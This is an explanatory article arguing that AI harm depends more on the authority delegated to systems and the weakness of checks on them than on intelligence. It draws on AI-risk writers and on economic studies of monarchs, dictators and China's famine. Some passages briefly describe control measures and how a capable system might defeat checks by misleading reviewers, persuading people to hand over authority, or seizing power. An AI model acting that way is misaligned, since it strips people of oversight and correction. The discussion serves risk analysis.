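# Risk from authority granted to mediocre AI systems rather than from superintelligence

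## What does it mean to say the danger lies in authority, not intelligence?

One view of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is that the harm a system does depends less on how intelligent it is than on how much authority it holds in the jobs people give it and how weak the checks on it are. Supporters point to rulers and officials of ordinary ability who did enormous damage because nobody could stop or correct them. Much of the other writing on catastrophic AI risk starts from superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more able than any person at almost every mental task.

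The view combines a causal claim with a recommendation. The claim is that, across cases, harm depends more on authority and weak checks than on intelligence. The recommendation is that institutions should therefore limit what they delegate to AI systems. Someone could accept the claim but reject the recommendation, perhaps because they think the work an AI does in a powerful post is worth an occasional disaster, or that a sufficiently able system would get around any limit. Someone who fears superintelligence might well reject the claim and still want the limits.

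### One system in three posts

Suppose a welfare office buys a system that reads claims for disability benefit. The office could use the same software in three ways. In the first, the system writes a recommendation and a caseworker decides. In the second, the system decides, and the payment stops when it refuses a claim, though the claimant can appeal to a tribunal. In the third, the system decides and the claimant cannot appeal.

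*Authority* is the power to make decisions that others must follow or that take effect without further approval. *Formal authority* is the right to decide under the law or an organisation's rules. *Real authority* is actual control over the outcome, regardless of who signs. The difference matters most in the advisory arrangement. A caseworker who has eighty files a day and signs whatever recommendation appears on the screen still has formal authority but no longer has real authority. The office is then close to running the second arrangement without having chosen it.

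*Delegation* means handing a decision to another person or system while keeping the right to take it back. The office that delegates is the *principal*, and the system that decides on its behalf is the *agent*. The agent's *discretion* is the range of choices it may make without asking. A system that may approve claims but must refer every refusal to a person has less discretion than one that may also refuse, and much less than one that may demand back five years of past payments.

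A *check* is any person or process that can block, reverse or punish a decision, such as the caseworker, the tribunal or an auditor. *Reversibility* is how fully and easily someone can undo a decision after finding it wrong. A tribunal can restore nine months of payments, but not the flat the claimant lost in month four. *Capability* is what a system can do at its best, whether or not anyone permits it to. Only capability is the same in all three arrangements.

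Some invented numbers help here. Say the office handles 100,000 claims a year and the system gets 3,000 of them wrong by refusing people who qualify. If caseworkers catch half of those errors, 1,500 wrongful refusals stand. If the system decides and a third of the wronged claimants appeal and win, 2,000 stand, and the other 1,000 people get their money late. With no appeal, all 3,000 stand. In rough form:

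harm ≈ n × e × (1 − c) × L

where n is the number of decisions, e the error rate, c the share of errors that checks catch, and L the average loss from an error that nobody catches, which is larger when the decision is hard to reverse. A vendor who halved the error rate would bring the no-appeal arrangement down to 1,500 wrongful refusals, which is where the worse system started when it had caseworkers behind it.

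In these terms, the descriptive claim is that n, c and L vary more from case to case than e does, and so explain more of the harm. Only evidence can settle whether that is true. The formula also implicitly assumes that the four quantities vary independently, but a capable enough system could change c by misleading the caseworker, or n by persuading people to give it a larger role. Most of the disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is about how much a system's ability can change these quantities.

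### Who has argued this, and how they differ

The scientist Gary Marcus gave the idea an early name, "MAI risk" (for mediocre AI), in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). The term refers to the danger from unreliable software that has many users and extensive access to the outside world. Marcus worried about this rather than "AGI risk", the danger from superintelligent machines beyond human control. "In many ways, the critical variable is not intelligence but power," Marcus wrote, adding that power often comes down to access and giving the example of a single idiot with the nuclear codes. A good part of Marcus's concern, though, was about criminals and terrorists using chatbots. That is a separate problem, because a fraudster with a chatbot is misusing a tool that nobody has put in a position of authority.

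David Chapman's online book *Better without AI* argues from history that we should fear AI's power rather than its intelligence. Writers on AI risk often reason that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so something smarter than humans would dominate humans. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Powerful technologies came in the last few thousand years, apparently through accumulated culture, while innate intelligence hardly changed. This is a good argument that intelligence isn't sufficient for power, but a weaker argument that it doesn't matter, since chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated nothing comparable.

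The most developed version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later clarified that this doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They think the word "intelligence" muddles the discussion, so they replace it with "capability" and "power", defining power as "the ability to modify one's environment". In these terms, the feared loss of control happens in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to loss of control.

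Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so the choice is which of the two steps to block. By their account, people who expect superintelligence have little hope of keeping power away from an arbitrarily capable system. Those people therefore work on the second step through alignment, the attempt to make sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can rely heavily on alignment, and would instead block the first step by preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

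The tools they propose come mostly from existing engineering. One is the security rule of "least privilege", under which each actor gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold, audits test it before and during use, and designers can make its actions reversible. The most obvious check is to have a person approve every action, but they are sceptical of it because it removes most of the benefit of automation. In practice, either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

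This argument partly depends on forecasts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, and in particular that it won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, the first step becomes much harder to block, because a persuasive system could convince people to hand over their authority. The essay also excludes military AI, which is a large gap given how often supporters of this view use nuclear weapons as an example.

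Power in their sense is wider than authority. A system that breaks into a bank's computers has gained power even though nobody authorised it to do so. A capable system can therefore gain power either because people grant it or because the system takes it. An office that refuses to let software decide benefit claims completely prevents the first but does very little to prevent the second.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by considering how to define intelligence. When asked what intelligence is, Patel answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner pointed out that this would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people alive. By the same standard, Patel concedes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.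 If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly don't have the most of it. Patel concludes that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate.

This is weak evidence about individuals. The best basketball player in the world is rarely the tallest, but height still helps enormously. Patel makes a more interesting point about groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. National scores on intelligence tests correlate with national outcomes far more strongly than individual scores correlate with individual incomes. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else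 in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

That picture supports the descriptive claim better than the practical one. If the firms that hand over the most decisions win, competition will push every other firm to hand over more. A reader of the essay's forum copy pointed out that the group argument can also work against Patel's conclusion, because thousands of near-identical AI copies working together look more like a nation than like Trevithick.

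Adam Elkus made a related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). Elkus complained that stories of AI takeover assume other people won't get in the machine's way, when in reality people mislead, resist and behave unpredictably. The main example is Putin's planning of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin relied on a tiny circle in which nobody had the power to contradict him, and informants and officers gave him the reports he wanted to hear. Elkus uses the case to show that neither cleverness nor dictatorial control guarantees success. But Putin's authority was enough to start a war on bad information, even though it wasn't enough to win it, and the authority view is about this kind of harm.

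The bleakest version is "Slopworld 2035" (2025), a fictional scenario by the blogger titotal in which AI that is less able than people ruins civilisation. It begins with a company that replaces its architects with a chatbot. The buildings are bad, but the developer who orders them makes money and the tenants have nowhere else to live. The same pattern spreads through other professions. Eventually, officials connect an AI early-warning system to the nuclear arsenal, and it mistakes balloons for missiles. titotal calls the story very unlikely, partly because the public would have to be far more receptive to AI than it is now. The argument for taking it seriously is that the AI could be much less capable than in the usual scenarios, and could cause the disaster by being bad at its job even if its goals were friendly.

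Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be mainly what keeps people in control of AI, since poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. "Slopworld 2035" is hard to reconcile with that expectation. In titotal's story, error-prone AI makes business sense because the person who pays for the system doesn't live with its mistakes. The same is true at the benefit office, where claimants live with the mistakes but aren't the ones buying the system. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the general problem and look to regulation to make companies bear the costs of poor safety, but the outcome then depends on regulators acting as well as on buyers noticing.

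By October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show had used the slogan as the title of an interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Its supporters agree on less than the slogan suggests. Marcus focuses on what the software can reach, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how engineers and regulators constrain it. titotal worries most about hype and about a few rich people who could impose bad systems on everyone else. Patel's May essay does not propose limiting delegation.

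### What "mediocre" means in late 2026

"Mediocre" is an odd word for current AI because its abilities are so uneven. In 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it did so without the ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Yet the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, still falls short of professional work on most projects. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) attributes the gap to the models' lack of basic learning abilities and calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

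In the useful sense of the word, a system is mediocre if it makes too many errors in its job to be left unchecked, however capable it is at other tasks. The benefit system with its 3,000 wrongful refusals may be good at advising on claims but mediocre at making the final decision, even though the software is the same in both roles.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Because the tool only raised alerts, doctors could still find sepsis without it. A version with the authority to rule sepsis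 out would have done far more harm at the same accuracy.

Unevenness of this kind makes it easy to misjudge which jobs a system is fit for. An employer could reasonably assume that a person capable of solving a Millennium Prize problem would learn to process benefit claims within a few weeks, but the same assumption is unsafe for current models. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* raises a different worry about this unevenness, that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in all others. In that scenario the danger comes from the superhuman skill, whereas on the authority view it comes from the system's mediocre abilities, once someone has taken the skill as a qualification for the job.

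The relative definition could become circular. If "mediocre" comes to mean "did harm when someone put it in charge", the claim is true by definition. The claim is testable only if someone measures the system's error rate at the actual job before the harm occurs, or at least independently of it.

### What the claim leaves open

This argument allows that intelligence can be dangerous too. The formula includes the error rate, and a more capable system can do more damage with the same authority if its goals are bad. Capability also affects authority, because people give bigger jobs to systems that impress them. Where the most capable systems also hold the most authority, it will be hard to say which of the two explains the harm.

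The claim also doesn't require superintelligence to be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept incoherent in its usual form, but others who separate intelligence from power don't share that opinion. Six months after the essay on power, Patel wrote that by 2030 AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the "normal technology" view is correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Narayanan thinks people should take that possibility seriously.

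People can worry about both the intelligence of AI systems and the authority given to them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat highly capable autonomous systems as one source of catastrophe, but add that more limited systems can also be hard to control when people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions. One of their pathways to permanent human disempowerment starts with a transfer of authority and needs no dramatic accident. They note that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome. People can delegate a great deal and remain in charge, provided they keep effective rights to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can still revise the arrangement.

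## Do a ruler's abilities matter less than the checks on the ruler?

Much of the historical argument for the authority view rests on hand-picked rulers such as Stalin and Putin, and anyone can pick dictators who fit. A fair test needs many rulers and some measure of how able each one was, how far other people could stop them and how their countries fared. It also has to separate ability from success, which is hard in hindsight. Historians tend to call the king of a thriving state wise, and a thriving state may find it easier to attract good leaders.

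Economists have studied this question through rulers who gained or lost power by chance. Their results support part of the authority view, but a ruler's ability seems to have mattered a great deal where nobody could check the ruler.

### The inbreeding test

The most direct evidence comes from *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, *Econometrica*, 2025). *History's Masters* covers 339 monarchs in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Its ability grades come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer who worked through the standard histories in the early 1900s and marked each ruler's intellect as plus, minus or in between. Woods rated 123 rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 in between.

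Woods also graded how well each state did. When a ruler's ability grade was one standard deviation higher, the state's grade was 0.62 standard deviations higher on average. Because Woods gave both grades, Ottinger and Voigtländer added two outcomes that don't depend on a historian's opinion: the change in the state's land area over the reign, and the change in the number of people living in its towns.

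Successful states may still have produced able rulers, rather than the other way round. Inbreeding helps test this possibility because hereditary succession gave the throne to the next in line regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had made some heirs much less fit than others. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain had a coefficient of 25.36%, although his parents were only uncle and niece, because their ancestors had been marrying each other for generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759 and had a coefficient of 3.9%, was among the most successful kings of his time.

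A ruler one standard deviation more inbred was about 0.29 standard deviations less able. The same difference in inbreeding was associated with a loss of 4.7% of territory over the reign. If inbreeding hurt the state only by making the ruler less able, each additional standard deviation of ability increased territory by about 16% (4.7 divided by 0.29) and urban population by about 14%.

A dynasty in trouble might have arranged a marriage between cousins for political reasons. The heir would then have inherited both a genetic handicap and a bad position, and the estimates would mix the effects of the two. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore discarded the inbreeding that came from the parents' own marriage and used only what had built up in earlier generations. The estimates rose slightly, to 21% for territory and 20% for urban population. Royal families also had no medical reason to avoid these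 marriages, since nobody established the harm until the twentieth century. Inbreeding may have damaged rulers' emotional stability as well as their intellect, but in a rough breakdown they attribute about three quarters of the effect to intellect.

Woods's grades are a weaker point. Woods was a eugenicist who expected marriage between successful royal families to produce better rulers. This prejudice works against the result, which makes the result more credible. The imprecision of the grades is a bigger worry. For their *Supplement to History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer had a research assistant regrade the rulers from encyclopedias without consulting Woods's work. The correlation between the two sets of grades was only about 0.5, and the verdicts were opposite for 20 of 171 rulers.

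### What parliaments changed

Some of these monarchs faced a parliament that could refuse them money, while others answered to nobody. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7. They counted a ruler as constrained if the score averaged above 4 between ten and five years before the reign began. Because this period predates the reign, a weak king's own failures can't have caused the constraint.

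The table shows the effect of a one standard deviation increase in a ruler's ability. A value of 0.142 means about 14%. The inbreeding method is the two-step calculation above. The plain comparison relates Woods's grades directly to the outcomes.

| Outcome and method | Unconstrained ruler | Difference under constraint | Constrained ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, inbreeding method | 0.142 | −0.178 | −0.036 |
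| Urban population, inbreeding method | 0.156 | −0.223 | −0.067 |
| Territory, plain comparison | 0.097 | −0.093 | 0.004 |
| Urban population, plain comparison | 0.103 | +0.032 | 0.135 |

For an unconstrained ruler, each standard deviation of ability raised territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16%. Adding the difference under constraint gives the effect for a constrained ruler: 0.142 − 0.178 = −0.036 for territory and 0.156 − 0.223 = −0.067 for urban population. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Clearly capable and clearly incapable rulers are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on Woods's scale. For an unchecked monarchy, this implies nearly 40% more territory at the end of a reign under a capable king than under an incapable one. Under a strong parliament, the king's ability apparently made little difference.

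Before 1600, English monarchs' ability was about as closely related to the state's performance as in Spain or France. After 1600, as parliament gained power through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution, the relationship became slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

The rough formula for harm would predict this pattern. When checks catch nearly every error, the decision-maker's ability changes the total harm very little, but when they catch none, it has its full effect. The finding is that the effect of ability depends on the checks. It would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that intellect doesn't matter, because a king's intellect did matter in countries without a parliament.

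In the same data, states with strong parliaments gained no more under an able king than under a dull one, which suggests that checks also limit the good a ruler can do. But states with constrained rulers don't seem to have fallen behind. At face value, urban population grew about 20% more under an average constrained ruler than under an average unconstrained one, slightly more than the gain from having a clearly capable unconstrained ruler. The estimate is only marginally significant, though, and strong parliaments arose mainly in north-western Europe, which was growing richer for other reasons too.

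The result for constrained rulers is not strong evidence. Only about 5% of the 332 reigns count as constrained, which is fewer than twenty rulers, and the inbreeding method can use only the reigns with good enough family trees. Econometricians measure how well inbreeding predicts the variable it stands in for with a statistic called F, and usually want a value of at least 10. For the term that captures the difference under constraint, F is 5.3. Prediction this weak tends to bias the estimate towards the plain comparison and makes the stated margin of error unreliable, so the true values could be far from −0.178 and −0.223.

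Ottinger and Voigtländer recognise the problem and also relate the outcomes directly to inbreeding, which avoids the weak step. One standard deviation more inbreeding was associated with a 4.0% loss of territory among unconstrained rulers and a gain of about 4.5% among constrained rulers. Parliaments are unlikely to have turned inbreeding into an advantage, so the gain probably reflects how few constrained reigns there are. The plain comparison for urban population, in the last row of the table, shows no dampening from constraints.

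Stronger support for the result comes from a different measure, the number of times parliament met. The effect of ability again disappears in the top quarter of cases, where parliaments met more than once every two years on average over a century. The measure is crude, but it doesn't depend on classifying each reign by hand. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that ability mattered for unchecked monarchs, but only suggestive that it stopped mattering for checked ones.

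### Territory as a measure of harm

A ruler who gains territory does not necessarily do less harm. Maria Theresa, whom Woods judged "able and very industrious", lost Silesia to Prussia but took land from Poland, leaving Austria 7% larger. These data count that as a success, although most Poles would have seen it as a harm.

Urban population has a similar problem. Capable rulers did not, on average, make towns inside their existing borders grow faster, and most of the gain came from acquiring towns from other states. Ottinger and Voigtländer reasonably left Woods's broader grade for state performance out of the test of constraints, because a state's institutions might have influenced his judgement of it. Both outcomes in that test therefore largely measure expansion. The result may mean that parliaments caught the mistakes of bad kings. It may also mean that they refused to fund the conquests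 of capable ones, and neighbouring countries would have benefited from that refusal.

Other results are closer to what people usually mean by harm. Capable rulers got into fewer international wars and won more of their battles. Their states also had better finances, administration, law and order, and general living conditions, although those judgements come mainly from the same histories as the grades for ability. In six states with usable income estimates, one standard deviation more ability was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more annual growth in income per person, which was roughly the average growth rate of the period. Ottinger and Voigtländer call this part of the work exploratory, and the available result covers rulers in general and does not compare checked rulers with unchecked ones.

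### Leaders who died in office

A second group of studies uses the deaths of modern leaders in office. Leaders usually lose power for reasons connected with the economy, but a heart attack or an air crash comes at a more or less random time. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 national leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Removing assassinations and cases without enough data left 57 deaths.

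For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth fluctuates anyway, so the question is whether these changes are larger than the ordinary changes in the same countries. Jones and Olken summarise the answer in a ratio, J, which should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. If the quality of one leader tells nothing about the quality of the next, the ratio converts into an effect on growth like this:

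effect of one standard deviation of leader quality = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the typical yearly fluctuation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. The formula gives 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for all leaders and 2.1 for autocrats. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democracies in their main analysis. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent where parties existed. It was also much stronger in countries without a legislature.

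The mean change in growth after the deaths was almost exactly zero. Some countries lost a good leader and others lost a terrible one. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party state and nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death in 1986.

"Leader quality" in the study means whatever it was about a leader that affected growth, including ideology and temperament, so the study isn't really a test of ability. There is no sign, for example, that Mao collectivised agriculture because he was unintelligent. Jones and Olken found that who is in charge matters more when nobody can overrule them. This fits the authority view fairly well, because that view doesn't require a damaging leader to be either stupid or brilliant.

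The test can detect a leader's effect only if the successor governs differently. If a democratic party replaces a dead prime minister with a colleague who has the same policies, growth won't change even if prime ministers matter a lot. Jones and Olken also found no leader effects on average in the poorest countries, and they speculate that state institutions there were too weak for leaders to have much influence. A dictator may have complete formal authority over a ministry of agriculture but, if the ministry doesn't function, much less real power to do good or harm.

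### Growth under personal rule

If checks matter within autocracies, one-man dictatorships should do worse than dictatorships in which a party or some other institution restrains the leader. *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025, revised January 2026), looks for this difference. *Personalist rule* is autocracy in which power rests with one person or a small group, as in Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Singapore and Mexico under its long-ruling party are examples of institutionalised autocracy.

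Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% under personalist rule. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years leaves a country 64% richer than it would otherwise be. In these raw averages, whether people could vote made little difference to growth as long as some institution backed the ruler or governed alongside them.

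The raw averages could mislead, because personalist rulers may take over countries that were already failing. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared each country's income before and after a change of regime, controlling for its income in the previous four years and for events that affected every country at once. Using their preferred measure of how far a dictator has consolidated power, they found that moving from institutionalised to personalist autocracy cut income per person by about 1% in the first year.

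But the penalty was statistically significant in only three of their seven main specifications, and two of those three used the same measure of personalism. The penalty did not appear with the measure of executive constraints from Polity, a long-running academic dataset on political regimes. This is awkward because Ottinger and Voigtländer based their scale for monarchs on the Polity method. The measures are also only weakly correlated with one another, mostly at around 0.2, and some classify Mao's China as personalist while others don't.

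Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy is bad for growth should also believe that the damage is concentrated in personalist regimes. They did not measure rulers' ability, so the result is not direct evidence about its effect. They list reasons why personalist rulers might decide badly regardless of talent, such as subordinates who hide bad news and appointments that reward loyalty over competence. The statistical evidence on how personalist rule harms growth is patchier. Depending on the measure of personalism, it suggests either lower private investment and more riots, or worse public services and more civil war.

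### How much of the variation is luck?

The spread of outcomes may be a better thing to compare than the average. A country without checks gets the full benefit of a good ruler and the full harm of a bad one, so unchecked regimes should have more extreme results in both directions. The economist Dani Rodrik called autocracy a "risky gamble" for this reason. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, and Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, both found that growth varies more among less democratic countries. In the data of Blattman and colleagues, both kinds of autocracy have a much wider spread of growth rates than democracies.

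It is tempting to credit this spread to the rulers. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, explain why that would be a mistake. They borrowed a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers contribute to test scores, and applied it to national leaders since 1950. The method treats a leader's growth record as a noisy signal and asks how much weight it deserves. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the weight is

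weight = σ²(leader) / (σ²(leader) + σ²(noise) / T)

where σ(leader) is the spread of true leader effects, σ(noise) is the spread of yearly growth caused by everything else, and T is the number of years in office. In autocracies and countries in transition, Easterly and Pennings put the leader spread at 1.35 percentage points and the noise at 5.0. In established democracies the figures are 1.04 and 2.6. An autocrat's six-year growth record therefore deserves a weight of about 30%, against nearly 50% for a democratic leader's. On the full method, an extra percentage point of growth in office is evidence of only about 0.17 points of contribution from the leader.

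In simulations where leaders' true effects on growth were known, judging leaders by growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, while assuming that every leader was exactly average gave an error of 1.5. The best method reduced the error only to 1.3. Applied to about 650 real leaders, that method could not distinguish the contributions of 93% from zero. That group includes Deng Xiaoping, whom many people consider the best example of a dictator who was good for growth. He is in it partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because the country also grew quickly under most of its other leaders. The clearest negative case is Raoul Cédras, who led Haiti after the 1991 coup. Eisenhower and Nixon are also on the negative list.

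This is compatible with the study of deaths in office. Easterly and Pennings assume that leaders matter, and they find a similar overall spread in leader effects to Jones and Olken's. The difficulty is telling which leaders were good. Their results do, however, weaken the comparison between regimes. They estimate a somewhat larger spread in autocracies than in democracies, but the difference is not statistically significant. Their figures also imply that rulers explain very little of the extra variability of growth in autocracies. The variance of yearly growth is about 19 squared percentage points higher there than in established democracies, and the wider spread of leader effects accounts for less than 1 of those 19.

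But that calculation probably understates the effect of rulers. The model assumes each leader has a constant effect throughout their time in office, so if a dictator governs tolerably for ten years and then starts a ruinous war, the damage will show up mostly as noise. Easterly and Pennings also exclude years in which income per person changed by more than 40%, which is a sensible precaution when estimating averages. The largest excluded cases include Iraq during the Gulf War and Rwanda during the genocide. The authority view is chiefly about years like those, so a method that removes or dilutes them can't provide strong evidence against it.

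Governments also have an interest in the growth figures they report. Easterly and Pennings mention work by Luis Martinez, who compared official figures with the brightness of countries at night and concluded that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. If he is right, autocracy harms growth more than most of these studies suggest. Blattman and colleagues made the same comparison for personalist regimes and found no consistent evidence that these regimes' figures are distorted relative to those of other autocracies.

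### Do educated leaders do better?

Modern leaders aren't graded on intellect, so researchers have used education instead. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol extended earlier research on leaders' deaths to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, and included leaders who left because of terminal illness. They concluded that economic growth is higher under more educated leaders. According to a 2011 blog post about the paper, also titled *Do educated leaders matter?*, growth fell by 0.71 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate education and by 0.05 after the death of a leader without one.

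By contrast, *What Good Is a College Degree?* (Carnes and Lupu, 2016) found that leaders with a college degree did about as well as leaders without one, or worse. Countries led by graduates were no more prosperous, and politicians with degrees were no less likely to be corrupt. The paper reexamined random changes of leader across countries and added evidence from close elections to the US Congress and from Brazilian municipalities that the government had picked at random for audits.

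Part of the difference may come from the two teams' cutoffs, since a postgraduate degree is much rarer than a college degree. Carnes and Lupu's results from Congress and from Brazilian towns also concern politicians who share power with many others or answer to auditors and courts. If checks dampen the effect of ability, education should matter little in these places. But this explanation is less convincing because Carnes and Lupu also found no effect of education in the cross-country data, which include many autocrats.

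Education is a poor proxy for ability because it also reflects family wealth and may shape a leader's opinions as much as their competence. Given the dispute, the evidence on intellect itself comes mainly from the monarchs.

### Nobody assigned the checks at random

Monarchs' inbreeding and the timing of modern leaders' deaths are both close to random, but countries did not get parliaments, parties or courts at random. The countries that had them differed in many other ways, and near-random variation in the ruler can't fully correct for those differences. Ottinger and Voigtländer can therefore say with some confidence how a more able king would have changed an unchecked monarchy, but with much less confidence how a parliament would have changed it.

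The effect of checks on a ruler is hard to separate from the effect of how the ruler was chosen. In *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol examined over 1,400 leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were around 20% more likely to select highly educated ones. If elections keep out the worst candidates, leaders in democracies will differ less from one another, and changing the leader will have less effect even if nobody restrains leaders in office. Jones and Olken acknowledge that constraints on leaders, the way countries choose them and the ease of removing bad ones tend to go together. Hereditary monarchs are better evidence of what checks do, because a parliament that limited a king's power had usually not chosen him.

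Testing an AI system thoroughly before giving it a job is a form of selection, while an appeal against its decisions is a check. The historical studies give some reason to think the two together reduce the damage, but much less evidence about how far one could replace the other.

Ottinger and Voigtländer cite research that offers some evidence of a similar pattern in companies, where chief executives mattered less when a well-defined governance structure constrained them. A firm is probably a closer comparison than a kingdom for most of the posts that AI systems now hold.

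The range of ability in all these studies is also narrow. The most and least capable monarchs in Europe were all human beings who had to sleep, rely on ministers and persuade people who were often at least as clever as they were. A monarch's ability may have had no effect under strong parliaments because their members could understand what the king was proposing. No historical dataset includes a king far more able than every member of parliament, so none can show whether parliament could have restrained one.

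## How does unchecked authority turn ordinary errors into disasters?

The usual explanation of how a ruler's bad decision becomes a catastrophe has five steps. Someone at the top gives an order based on an ordinary mistake, such as an optimistic forecast. Subordinates who notice the mistake are afraid to say so. The people who carry out the order have no right to refuse it. The order applies everywhere at once, so even districts with wiser governors must follow it. Nobody can remove the person responsible, so the mistake lasts until that person changes course.

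Fear and obedience lower c in the rough formula for harm, national reach raises n, and delay raises L. The harm can therefore be severe even if the error rate is not high.

### The grain quota

Economists have studied one such disaster, China's famine of 1959 to 1961, in unusual detail. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and farm collectively. Grain output per person fell by 15% in 1959. The famine killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

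*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) starts from the puzzle that the countryside had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. The paper estimates that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy labour. The lower figure looks too low to meet most people's needs for long, but the average also exceeded the higher one, so the food must have been in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more grain per person, a pattern that appears only in the famine years.

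Their explanation is how the state collected grain. It had banned private markets and private stores, and a Standing Committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions. Early each year, the government fixed how much grain each province would hand over in the autumn. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice the targets relied on harvests from two or more years earlier. The state aimed to take everything above what a region needed for food and seed, which left no margin if the forecast was wrong.

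Meng and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. Four years in five are normal, and region A grows 250 tons while region B grows 170. In a bad year, both harvests are 20% smaller. The planners know these odds and want everyone to eat equally, so they take each region's expected surplus regardless of the actual harvest.

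| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, region A goes hungry even though it grows the most grain and the country has 336 tons and needs only 300. If the planners had waited for the harvest, they could have given each region 112 tons. The planners in this example are competent. They have the probabilities right and overestimate A's harvest by only a fifth.

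Meng and colleagues estimated the government's forecast for each province and compared it with the actual harvest to see how much of the famine the rigid quotas explain. Deaths rose as the harvest fell further below the forecast. By what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths, leaving the rest to other causes, including the wider policies of the Great Leap.

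The rigidity also had a sensible purpose. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to win promotion. Setting quotas without their reports gave them less reason to lie, but it also meant the government couldn't adjust the quotas when the reports were accurate. After the famine the government kept the system but cut its share from almost 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, so its forecasts could be wrong by a fifth without causing deaths.

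### What Beijing knew

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the second step in the chain the "dictator's dilemma". As Blattman and colleagues describe it, people who fear reprisal censor themselves, so the ruler loses information needed to survive.

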